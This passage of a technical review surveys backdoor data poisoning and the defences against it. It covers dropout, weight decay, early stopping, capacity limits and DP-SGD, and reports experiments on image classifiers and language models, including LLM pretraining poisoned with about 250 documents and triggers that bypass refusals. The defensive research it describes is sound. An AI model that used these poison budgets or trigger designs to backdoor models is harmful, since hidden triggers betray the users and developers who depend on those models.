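Like the backdoor learning slope, exposure can overstate what a model will do. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which applies canaries to the fine-tuning of language models, measures recovery separately because a secret can rank first among the candidates without the model ever producing it.

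### Switching units off in a finished model

Li, Zhang and Ma (2024) discovered the robustness of stored triggers by accident while developing a defence in *BeniFul*. They trained ResNet-34 networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-100 and then randomly dropped outputs from the fourth residual block, near the end of the network. They tested BadNets, which alters nine pixels in a corner, AdvDoor, which adds a calculated pattern of noise, and WaNet, which slightly warps the image.

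| Share of outputs dropped | Clean accuracy | Attack success, BadNets | Attack success, AdvDoor | Attack success, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.5% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 80% | 65.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 90% | 55.3% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| 95% | 33.4% | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90.8% |

With 95% of the outputs removed, the network lost more than half of its clean accuracy, but the backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time.

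Li, Zhang and Ma take this as a sign that the features for triggered inputs are sparse, meaning that few are active. Sparsity alone would not produce this result, because dropping 95% of the outputs at random would usually remove a trigger that depended on only one or two of them. If any one surviving output were enough to activate the backdoor, about 56 outputs would have to carry the BadNets trigger to give a success rate of 94%. That could still be a small share of a large layer, so the trigger's features may be both sparse and redundant.

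Some of the attacks' success may have nothing to do with the trigger. A network that assigns every image to the attacker's class has an attack success rate of 100%, and damaged networks often assign most images to one class. At Li, Zhang and Ma's default φ of 10%, that is likely to be the target class, which in CIFAR-100 has roughly ten times as many training examples as any other. In the table, the network still classifies a third of clean images correctly at 95% dropout, so it can be assigning at most about two thirds of them to the target class. At 80% dropout, that limit is about 35%, but the attacks succeed at least 99% of the time, so the trigger must still account for much of their success.

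Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, observed this fallback directly and used it to find poisoned training examples. Their method, prediction shift backdoor detection, trains a network on the suspicious data without dropout, then runs each training image through it with and without dropout and compares the predictions. At one dropout rate in a poisoned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, about 80% of predictions on clean images changed, almost all of them to the attacker's target class, while predictions on poisoned images hardly changed. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, predictions on clean images mostly moved to some other class, so the fallback is not always the attacker's target.

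The detector scores each image x by how much confidence in its original prediction c falls under dropout:

$$\text{PSU}(x)=P_c(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}P_c^{(i)}(x)$$

P_c(x) is the network's confidence in class c without dropout, and P_c^{(i)}(x) is its confidence in the same class on the i-th of K passes with dropout. A small fall in confidence under dropout suggests a trigger. The owner needs a small set of clean, unlabelled images to set the dropout rate and the threshold. Li, Chen and colleagues use the fall in confidence as a score and flag any image that would rank in the lowest quarter of scores on that clean set, so they also lose a sizeable share of clean data.

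They tested seven attacks on three image datasets. The table shows averages, with one of the seven attacks, Adaptive-Blend, always at a φ of 1% or 2%:

| Dataset | φ for the other six attacks | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.4% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 97.3% | 15.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 10% | 95.5% | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5% | 93.7% | 18.9% |
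| Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 92.9% | 12.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the flagged images lowers φ, but it may not lower it enough. Against the Blend attack, which overlays a faint picture on the whole image, the detector caught 89.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 17.6% of the clean ones at φ = 5% on CIFAR-10. In a training set of 50,000, about 250 poisoned images would remain among 39,000 clean ones, a φ of 0.6%. Granziol and Flynn's network learned a different trigger with 70% to 90% success at half that fraction. With a detector like this, the attacker would need about eight times as much poison to reach the same φ after filtering, and one who can supply it may still succeed. The detector caught essentially all of the Blend images at φ = 10%, so it was weaker at 5%. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a smaller amount of poison leaves a less robust path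 through the network.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and adds a term to the training loss that makes clean images as stable under dropout as poisoned ones. The detector still caught at least 96.7% of the poisoned images, because it selected a higher dropout rate. An attacker who only supplies data cannot change the loss and would have to design a trigger that fades under dropout, which they did not test.

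*Don't Trigger Me!* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) uses dropout itself as the trigger. An attacker who controls training teaches the network to give the target label whenever a chosen neuron is dropped, then leaves dropout on at a very low rate after deployment. On three image datasets, with a dropout rate of 0.1%, submitting any ordinary input up to 5,000 times almost always produced the target label at least once, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points.

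### Dropout during training and fine-tuning

None of these tests shows whether a network trained with dropout needs more poison. Experiments that vary both the training dropout rate and φ seem to be rare, if any have been published. Fine-tuning language models with LoRA would suit such experiments, because LoRA software usually has a separate dropout setting for the adapter, the small correction that is trained. The closest studies vary other things. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) measures the minimum poison fraction, the variation between random seeds, how far a backdoor extends beyond the exact trigger, and how easily it can be detected. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning at different poison fractions, adapter sizes and initial weights.

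The linear calculation suggests that adapter dropout would have little effect. If the trigger affects 100 of the adapter's inputs equally and dropout removes 10% of them, the response to the trigger falls by about 0.1%. A real trigger would not affect the inputs so evenly, but the attacker would notice a difference only if the dropout rate were very high or the trigger were concentrated in very few inputs.

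Dropout might also make an existing backdoor harder to remove. Arpit and colleagues mention earlier work in which dropout reduced catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network trains on new data. An owner who fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean data to erase a backdoor relies on that forgetting.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, use dropout in a way that avoids this problem, by applying it to the frozen pretrained weights. They start from the finding of Zhao and colleagues that LoRA often leaves a backdoor intact. For a single layer, the fine-tuned weights are W_pre + sΔW, where W_pre holds the poisoned pretrained weights, ΔW is the correction and s is a scaling factor. The correct label beats the attacker's on a triggered input when s exceeds

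$$s^\star=\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

The two σ terms are the largest amounts by which W_pre and ΔW can stretch an input. ρ_bd measures how strongly the pretrained weights favour the attacker's label, ρ_cl how strongly the correction favours the right one, and ρ_tr how much the trigger can disturb the correction. (Luong and Chen's printed assumption sets only a minimum for the backdoor's strength, but the formula needs its exact value. Setting ρ_bd to 1 gives a threshold that is always high enough.)

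In BERT and RoBERTa, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre, so ordinary LoRA rarely reached the threshold. ρ_cl was probably low too, because the poisoned model could already do much of the clean task, which left the correction little to learn. One poisoned BERT classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them. Dropping part of W_pre during fine-tuning makes the pretrained weights less reliable, so the correction has to learn more of the clean task. This should raise ρ_cl and lower the threshold.

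Luong and Chen combine this with a penalty that steers the correction away from the main directions of the pretrained weights, and they enlarge the correction after training. They report that the full method substantially reduces attack success while maintaining clean accuracy. The method applies dropout while the owner trains on clean data, so the dropout helps remove an existing backdoor but does not affect how much poison the attacker needed to plant it.

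## Do smaller models, shorter training or stronger regularizers help more?

Besides using weight decay and dropout, a network's owner can add a loss term that shapes internal representations, choose a smaller model, stop training sooner, or cap how far any one example can move the weights. Limiting training has produced some of the largest measured drops in attack success, in one case from 97% to 8%. It works only when the network learns its task before the trigger, and many networks learn the trigger first.

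### Four regularizers on flower photographs

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, made an early attempt to compare such choices under one set-up. They started from three classifiers already trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, NasNet, and NasNet-Mobile, a version small enough for phones. They fine-tuned each on poisoned copies of CIFAR-10 and of Flowers, a set of about 4,200 photographs of five kinds of flower. Their attacker replaces 10% of the target class with triggered images from the other classes, which makes φ about 2% on Flowers and 1% on CIFAR-10. Three networks, four triggers and every possible target class gave 180 runs. The results for a black square as the trigger were:

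| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Attack success after retraining on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 88% | 75% | 8% |
| Flowers | NasNet | 87% | 65% | 18% |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 74% | 74% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 93% | 74% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 87% | 67% | 5% |

The small network was the most resistant on Flowers, though its accuracy was four or five points lower. It had little advantage on CIFAR-10, and when the trigger was a faint sine wave over the whole image, it was more vulnerable than the larger network (79% against 63%). Size alone therefore does not determine how vulnerable a network is, although Cinà and colleagues did find the deeper of two ResNets easier to backdoor.

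All 180 runs used early stopping, which ended training after five epochs without an improvement in validation accuracy. Several combinations of network and trigger still gave success rates above 60%. Validation accuracy on ordinary images barely reflects whether the network has learned the trigger, so nothing in this common rule makes training stop before that happens.

For the comparison of regularizers, Truong and colleagues kept to ResNet-50, Flowers and the black square, and trained 50 networks for each technique and 50 with none. They chose four techniques that act on the network's last hidden layer or on its raw class scores, called logits:

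- Logit squeezing penalizes the length of the vector of logits, which keeps the network from becoming very confident.
- Contrastive loss pulls the internal representations of two images together if they have the same label, and pushes them at least a set distance apart if they don't.
- Manifold mixup blends the representations of two images in a random proportion and trains the network to answer with the two labels blended in the same proportion.
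- Soft-nearest-neighbour loss looks at each image's neighbours in the batch, weights them by closeness, and measures how much of that weight falls on images with the same label.

Soft-nearest-neighbour loss cut the average attack success rate from 82% to 51%, and logit squeezing and contrastive loss lowered it by less. Truong and colleagues also report that some regularization had no effect or raised attack success slightly, presumably meaning manifold mixup, the only one of the four methods they don't list as lowering it. Clean accuracy did not change with mixup and fell only marginally with the other three.

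The 31-point drop is hard to rely on. Success varied far more from run to run with soft-nearest-neighbour loss than with any other technique, so an owner who trains one network may get much less protection than the average suggests. It is also unclear what the loss did. Its usual form, with h for an image's representation and T for a constant that sets how quickly closeness fades, is

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/T}}$$

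Minimizing this loss draws images with the same label together. The numerator in the paper's formula sums over images with different labels, which would mix the classes. That may be a misprint, but the two versions should affect a backdoor differently. Poisoned images carry the target label, so a loss that gathers images by label draws them towards the target class, as the attacker intends.

φ stayed the same throughout this test, so it cannot show whether the loss flattened the poison-fraction curve or only moved it. The attacker's own choices also mattered as much as the regularizer. On Flowers, with no regularizer and the same φ, success against ResNet-50 ranged from 24% for the sine wave to 75% for the black square.

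Later work has mostly identified more factors that matter. Truong and colleagues named the choice of optimizer as an open question, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and momentum were significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images, weakened all four attacks they tested. In this more standard set-up, the success rates of two attacks that need no trigger fell from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19%. Some backdoor researchers switch augmentation off for this reason, so their undefended networks lack a regularizer that most real image classifiers have. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of the four techniques over a range of φ.

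### Stopping before the network learns the trigger

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, report a much larger effect from training less. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on poisoned text and saw two phases. In the first, which they call moderate fitting, the model learns the task and mostly ignores the trigger. In the second, overfitting, it learns the trigger too. Keeping the model in the first phase therefore gives a working classifier largely without the backdoor.

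They tried three ways of doing this. Two are simple: cutting the number of epochs from 10 or 15 to as few as one, and cutting the learning rate up to fortyfold. The third limits capacity. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA does not defend well, so they generate all the parameters that LoRA or a similar method adds, strung into one long vector V, from a narrow bottleneck:

$$V=\text{Proj}_2\bigl(\sigma(\text{Proj}_1(E))\bigr)$$

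E is a trainable vector and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Proj₁ compresses E to between 1 and 256 numbers, and Proj₂ then expands the result to full length.

The table gives results on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The triggers are a fixed added sentence, rewriting in the style of the Bible, and rare words such as "cf".

| Trigger | What changed | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
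|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Bottleneck 32 → 4 | 97.2% → 8.1% | 94.5% → 93.7% |
| Added sentence | Bottleneck 32 → 1 | 100% → 42.2% | 94.6% → 92.8% |
| Added sentence | Epochs 15 → 1 | 100% → 35.2% | 94.6% → 90.8% |
| Added sentence | Learning rate 2×10⁻⁵ → 5×10⁻⁷ | 100% → 60.8% | 94.8% → 91.6% |
| Bible style | Bottleneck 32 → 1 | 86.0% → 60.9% | 94.7% → 91.4% |
| Bible style | Epochs 15 → 1 | 87.3% → 61.8% | 94.3% → 93.8% |
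| Bible style | Learning rate 2×10⁻⁵ → 5×10⁻⁷ | 86.2% → 42.2% | 94.2% → 91.8% |

The defence against rare-word triggers is almost complete, since even a clean model with 94% accuracy gets about 6% of reviews wrong. The other triggers still work, but less well. Defending against them can also raise the error rate substantially. Training for one epoch instead of fifteen to counter the added-sentence trigger raised it from 5.4% to 9.2%. Zhu and colleagues did not report how much results vary between random seeds.

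The capacity limit may work by slowing training. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, Proj₂ is trainable and has at least one weight for every added parameter, so even a bottleneck of width one can produce any V. But the width affects how fast V changes. Adam moves each weight by roughly the same amount per step, so the step in V grows roughly in proportion to the width. Going from 32 to 4 would then resemble an eightfold cut in the learning rate, and all three methods would work by limiting how far the weights move.

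Zhu and colleagues also varied φ while keeping the bottleneck at 1, which almost no other study of regularization does. With rare words as the trigger, success rose only from 10% to 14% as φ went from 2.5% to 12.5%, so it stays near its lowest level over the range an attacker could plausibly reach. With a trigger that changes the sentence structure, success was 42% at φ = 10% and 66% at φ = 20%. A bottleneck of 1 thus protects against the rare-word trigger but only weakens the sentence-structure trigger. On AG News, a dataset of news articles, cutting epochs or the learning rate barely reduced the success of the sentence-structure trigger. They suspect that this trigger alters the articles so heavily that the model learns it easily.

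### Triggers that come first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found the reverse order in image classifiers. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a small residual network from random weights on each version, and tracked the loss on clean and on poisoned images. The loss on poisoned images fell much faster for all nine attacks. For six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs, when the network had barely begun to tell cats from dogs. The network learned stronger attacks faster, and it learned the same attack faster at a higher φ.

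The proposed explanation is that the trigger is easier to learn than the clean images. Clean images vary a great deal and some are hard, whereas the trigger is one pattern that always predicts one label. This simplicity makes the attack easy to carry out and also makes the network learn it quickly.

Early stopping would hurt here. A network stopped at epoch two would have learned the backdoor but little of the task, and each further epoch improves performance on the task while the backdoor stays the same. The owner also can't simply remove the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and two of the attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images, so those that remain are enough. If the owner waits until about epoch 20, many clean images have a low loss too.

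Li and colleagues therefore turn the speed of the trigger against it. For the first 20 of 100 epochs they replace each example's loss ℓ by

$$\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell,\qquad \gamma=0.5$$

When an example's loss drops below γ, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images stays around γ, but the loss on poisoned images falls below it because the network learns them so fast. The owner then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and for the remaining epochs trains normally on the rest while raising the loss on that 1%. This breaks the link between trigger and label, even though most of the poisoned images remain in the training set. Flooding, a regularizer designed to prevent overfitting by keeping the loss above a fixed level, also separated the poisoned images very effectively.

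Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. It left average success rates of 7.3% on traffic signs and 6.0% on a subset of ImageNet. Triggers that blend into the whole image were harder to remove, and the Blend attack still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time. With φ raised to 50%, the method still cut the success rates of four attacks to between 5% and 27%, but at 70% two of them succeeded more than 60% of the time.

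The defences reportedly caused no loss of accuracy, and average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 even rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. Part of that rise may be because Li and colleagues used data augmentation with the defences but not with the undefended attacks. *TARE* (2026) documents a similar problem in the networks of BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and defences. For three attacks, including the image-warping WaNet, training never lowered the learning rate, so those networks had not finished learning. Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 that their defence, CGD, improved clean accuracy on the WaNet network by 3.4%. When *TARE* applied the defence to a matching network that had never seen any poison, that network gained 2.4 points too. With a schedule that lowers the learning rate smoothly, the clean network instead lost 0.4 points. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from extra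 training, which hid a loss of accuracy caused by the defence.

### What decides the order

Zhu and colleagues investigated why their results conflicted with those of Li and colleagues. They fine-tuned VGG16, an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10. At a low learning rate, it mostly learned the task in the first few epochs and the patch trigger only afterwards, as RoBERTa had done. They suggest that pre-training explains the difference, because a network that can already extract useful features needs few steps to learn the task, while one starting from random weights must build those features when the trigger is already easy to learn. Cutting both the epochs and the learning rate weakened the patch backdoor but also lowered accuracy somewhat, and it didn't help against a trigger blended over the whole image.

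The linear theory gives a rough estimate of how much early stopping can help. In the worked example, with m = 2 and a trigger of strength 6, the s in the early-stopping share 1 − e^(−ts) is 1 + m² = 5 along the class direction and 1 + 36φ along the trigger direction. If the owner stops once the class weight has reached 90% of its final value, and we ignore the interaction between the two directions, the trigger weight has reached 72% of its final value at φ = 5% and 47% at φ = 1%. Above φ of about 11%, the model learns the trigger faster than the classes, so stopping early favours the attacker. Pre-training in effect raises s for the task, so the model learns the classes faster relative to the trigger.

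Training less helps a model learn the task without the trigger only when the model learns the trigger later than the task, or when the trigger needs something the task doesn't, such as larger weights or more steps. The model's owner usually can't check whether this is true, because a test would require the trigger. The attacker can also influence it, since a larger φ or a trigger spread over the whole input tends to make the model learn the trigger earlier.

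The method also hinders learning of anything else that is rare in the data. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a mix of 6,920 film reviews and 464 news articles, so news made up about 6% of the set. Reducing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy on the reviews from 94.6% to 92.2%, but accuracy on the news fell from 95.4% to 71.2%. A test set made up mostly of common cases would barely show this loss. And if the backdoor is already in the pre-trained weights, restricting training makes things worse for the model's owner, as Zhao and colleagues showed.

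### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A more drastic regularizer limits each training example separately. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, is a training method designed to protect the privacy of people in the data. At each step it shortens any example's gradient gᵢ that is longer than a limit C, sums the results over a batch of B examples, and adds random noise:

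$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) proposed gradient shaping as a defence after finding that poisoned examples produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. The defence helped against several kinds of poisoning, and it forced the attacker to use more poisoned examples in one attack. However, most of the attacks tested had no trigger.

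*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) explains how gradient clipping affects the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. In logistic regression without clipping, doubling the loss gradient of each poisoned example halves that number. With clipping, increasing a gradient's norm beyond the threshold C has no further effect, so the attacker has to add more poisoned examples instead.

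The method guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, where ε is the privacy budget. For k poisoned examples the factor is roughly e^(kε). Ma, Zhu and Hsu used this to show that the attacker's expected loss can't fall below e^(−kε) of its value on clean data. At ε = 1 this lower bound is 0.7% of the clean value for five poisoned examples, and effectively zero for fifty. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains stronger certificates from the same kind of training through a tighter analysis, and extends them to attackers who alter both training and test inputs. Its experiments are on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The simple bound is too weak to be useful against hundreds of poisoned examples, where only measurements can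 show whether the defence works.

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested DP-SGD against a 4×4 patch backdoor on CIFAR-10. They retrained only the final layers of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. With half of one class poisoned (φ = 5%) and no defence, clean accuracy was 91.2% and the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time. When they lowered φ to 1%, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept attack success to 1% or less, with a clean accuracy of 88.7%. At ε = 1, the drop in clean accuracy was closer to ten points. Attack success rose again as they added poisoned images at a fixed ε. These accuracy losses are probably on the low side for image classifiers, because the total noise grows with the number of trained weights and they trained few.

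A language model showed the same pattern. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on poisoned film reviews, using DP-SGD at ε = 1. DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 examples, about 0.1% of the training set, but not one planted with 3,367, or 5%. Clean accuracy fell by less than eight points. DP-SGD clearly raised the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, but the study tested only two poisoning rates, so the new threshold could lie anywhere between them.

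Constraining training even further does not always help. In one of Razmi and colleagues' settings, with strong noise, a small C and a low learning rate, the network seemed to keep the trigger while failing to learn the task. They suspect the trigger survived because it is striking and identical in every poisoned image. This fits what Li and colleagues saw, that when the weights can barely change, the network first learns whatever is easiest.

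Attackers can also adapt to clipping. *HaS-Nets* (2020) tested a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where clipping with light noise held ordinary backdoors to 10–20% success. An attack that softened the labels of its poisoned images, making their gradients small enough to pass under the clipping limit, reached 63%. In another test, the ordinary attack did better than the one with softened labels, probably because the noise drowned out the smaller gradients.

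## Do poison budgets in large language models depend on regularization?

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can try to poison the data in either stage. The poison budgets discussed so far were mostly fractions of a training set, but in pretraining the number of poisoned documents seems to matter far more than their share, which changes what a regularizer would have to achieve.

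### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

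Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and they considered a rise of 50 noticeable degradation. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack never worked.

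An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up a smaller and smaller share of the training text as the models grew. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if the share had to stay the same as in the smallest model:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
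| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model here, that would be about 155,000 documents.

Souly and colleagues then tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They varied φ from 0.1% to 5% by changing how often a batch contained poison and how much of the batch was poisoned. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates whatever φ was, except that attacks needed more examples when the poison was concentrated in a few batches. Souly and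 colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text, so fifty examples in one batch have less effect than fifty spread over many.

The results don't rule out slow growth in the budget. The threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents at every model size, so a rise from 110 to 240 would have gone undetected. Since the training text grew about 22-fold, the budget could have grown at most as the 0.3 power of the amount of text. At that rate, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need fewer than 900 documents. But 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and gibberish is an unusual goal for an attacker. A backdoor that has to survive later safety training might need more poison.

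The rule may also fail for other kinds of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. In that work, a universal backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

### What the curve shifts against

The poison fraction is a poor basis for comparing these models. Their curves nearly coincide when plotted against the number of poisoned documents. With the poison fraction on the axis instead, the curve shifts left by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, with no change in regularization, which could make large models look more fragile.

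This also changes how much protection a shift to the right gives. In the earlier image classifier example, a stronger penalty quadrupled the budget from 500 to 2,000 doctored images, which could put the attack out of reach. In pretraining, the same factor would raise the budget from 250 documents to 1,000, which one person could publish on a few websites. A regularizer would have to multiply the budget by hundreds or thousands before the number of documents became a serious obstacle.

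In the kernel theory of wide networks, m poisoned examples have a pull of m/(nλ + m) on a triggered input, where n is the size of the training set. At a fixed penalty λ, the attacker therefore needs to poison a fixed fraction of the data. Souly and colleagues trained the same model on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This fourfold increase in n should have raised a threshold of at least 100 documents to at least 400, but 250 documents worked equally well in both cases. If the formula describes the right mechanism at all, the effective λ in these runs must have been too small to determine the budget.

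A rough estimate suggests why. Suppose some weights serve only the trigger, and clean text neither strengthens nor weakens them. AdamW shrinks them by a share ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is one part in 100,000. If the poisoned documents arrive evenly over T steps and each gives these weights the same push, the share of the total push that remains at the end is

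$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta\lambda T}}{\eta\lambda T}$$

This comes to 91% after 20,000 steps, 63% after 100,000 and 25% after 400,000, so the attacker would need 1.1, 1.6 or 4 times as many documents, respectively, as without weight decay. In the run of 100,000 steps, doubling λ would raise the budget by about half, and raising λ tenfold would multiply the budget by about six.

These settings are illustrative, and the estimate ignores that real schedules lower the learning rate over time, normalization layers cancel the effect of shrinking many of the weights, and Adam-type optimizers don't move the weights by the same amount for every document. Still, it suggests that ordinary weight decay would change the budget by a small factor, unless the run is very long. It also suggests that decay is not what makes a backdoor fade in pretraining. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models on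 clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened. At the settings above, weight decay would remove less than 2% of a weight in that time, so the clean text probably caused most of the fading. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they tried only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule.

Their experiments varied model size, the amount of clean text, and the number, density and timing of the poisoned examples, but were not designed to test weight decay or dropout.

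### Does a bigger model need more poison?

Smaller image classifiers were often harder to backdoor. In the pretraining experiments, a 22-fold difference in model size had no visible effect, but even the smallest model had 600 million parameters, which is ample capacity to learn one rule about one phrase. Souly and colleagues had expected two effects of scale to work against each other, since larger models are trained on more clean text but need fewer examples to learn. Their runs with half and twice the text suggest that the amount of clean text has only a weak effect, at least in the two smaller models.

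Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, though they did not compare model sizes. They varied the numbers of poisoned and harmless examples separately, and again the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success. For each poisoned example, however, they added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These contrasting examples turn out to matter a great deal, and there were always as many of them as poisoned examples.

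### A theory of damage without a trigger

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, give exact formulas for a poisoned model with a ridge penalty, but they study how much poisoning worsens predictions on clean text, and their theory contains no trigger. In their pretraining runs, the relative rise in perplexity was close to a power law, Cφ^a, with a non-integer exponent a.

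They first prove that a = 2 whenever the training loss changes smoothly with φ. In that case, the best weights move by an amount proportional to φ. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small movement of this size raises it by an amount proportional to φ². A fractional exponent is therefore surprising and needs another explanation.

Halder and colleagues study linear regression on data with rare but very strong examples. Their model has P weights and D training examples, and each example involves a single weight chosen at random. The strength of a clean example exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so a smaller q makes extreme examples more common. The learner clips the influence of each example at a level τ. The poisoned examples carry a label error that grows with τ but stays small enough to escape the clipping. Raising τ preserves more of what the model learns from the rare strong examples,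 but it also increases the harm from poison. They find that the best τ balances these two effects and depends on φ.

The result depends on how much data there is for each weight:

$$\text{few examples per weight:}\quad K\tau^{-q}+C\varphi\tau^2\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\text{damage}\propto\varphi^{\,q/(q+2)}$$

$$\text{many examples per weight:}\quad \propto\left(A\tau^{-(q-1)}+B\varphi\tau\right)^2\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\text{damage}\propto\varphi^{\,2-2/q}$$

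K, C, A and B don't depend on φ or τ. When data are scarce, a poisoned example spoils the weight it affects because that weight has only a few clean examples to correct it, and φ determines how many weights go wrong. When data are plentiful, every weight reflects an average over many examples, and φ determines how far each one moves. For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 when data are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful, so a hundredfold reduction in φ cuts the damage tenfold and a hundredfold, respectively. Simulations of the model agreed with both exponents.

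Both exponents apply when the penalty is zero. For a positive λ, Halder and colleagues give the damage in the scarce-data case, where P/D stays fixed as φ shrinks. It is still proportional to φτ², with a coefficient proportional to the average of

$$\frac{1}{\bigl(\lambda+\tfrac{P}{D}(Q+1)\bigr)^2}$$

Here Q is the total strength of the clean examples that involve a given weight. A larger λ makes the coefficient smaller, so the model tolerates more poison for the same damage. When P/D is small, the term added to λ is roughly the variance of the clean inputs, so λ has little effect unless it is comparable to that variance. The linear models discussed earlier gave the same condition. Setting λ equal to the variance would cut the damage to about a quarter, but it would also halve every correctly learned weight and leave a quarter of the clean signal unexplained.

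Halder and colleagues don't derive the number of documents that a backdoor needs. One can, however, apply their ridge formula to a weight that no clean example involves, which is a fair description of a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else. With N poisoned examples on it, the model learns this share of the attacker's label:

$$\frac{N}{N+\lambda D/P}$$

The number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to λ and to the amount of data per weight, D/P. If developers keep D/P constant as they scale up, as Souly and colleagues did in their main runs, the formula predicts the same budget at every model size. The match with their results is probably a coincidence. The formula also predicts that the budget at a fixed model size is four times larger with twice the data than with half the data, and they did not find this.

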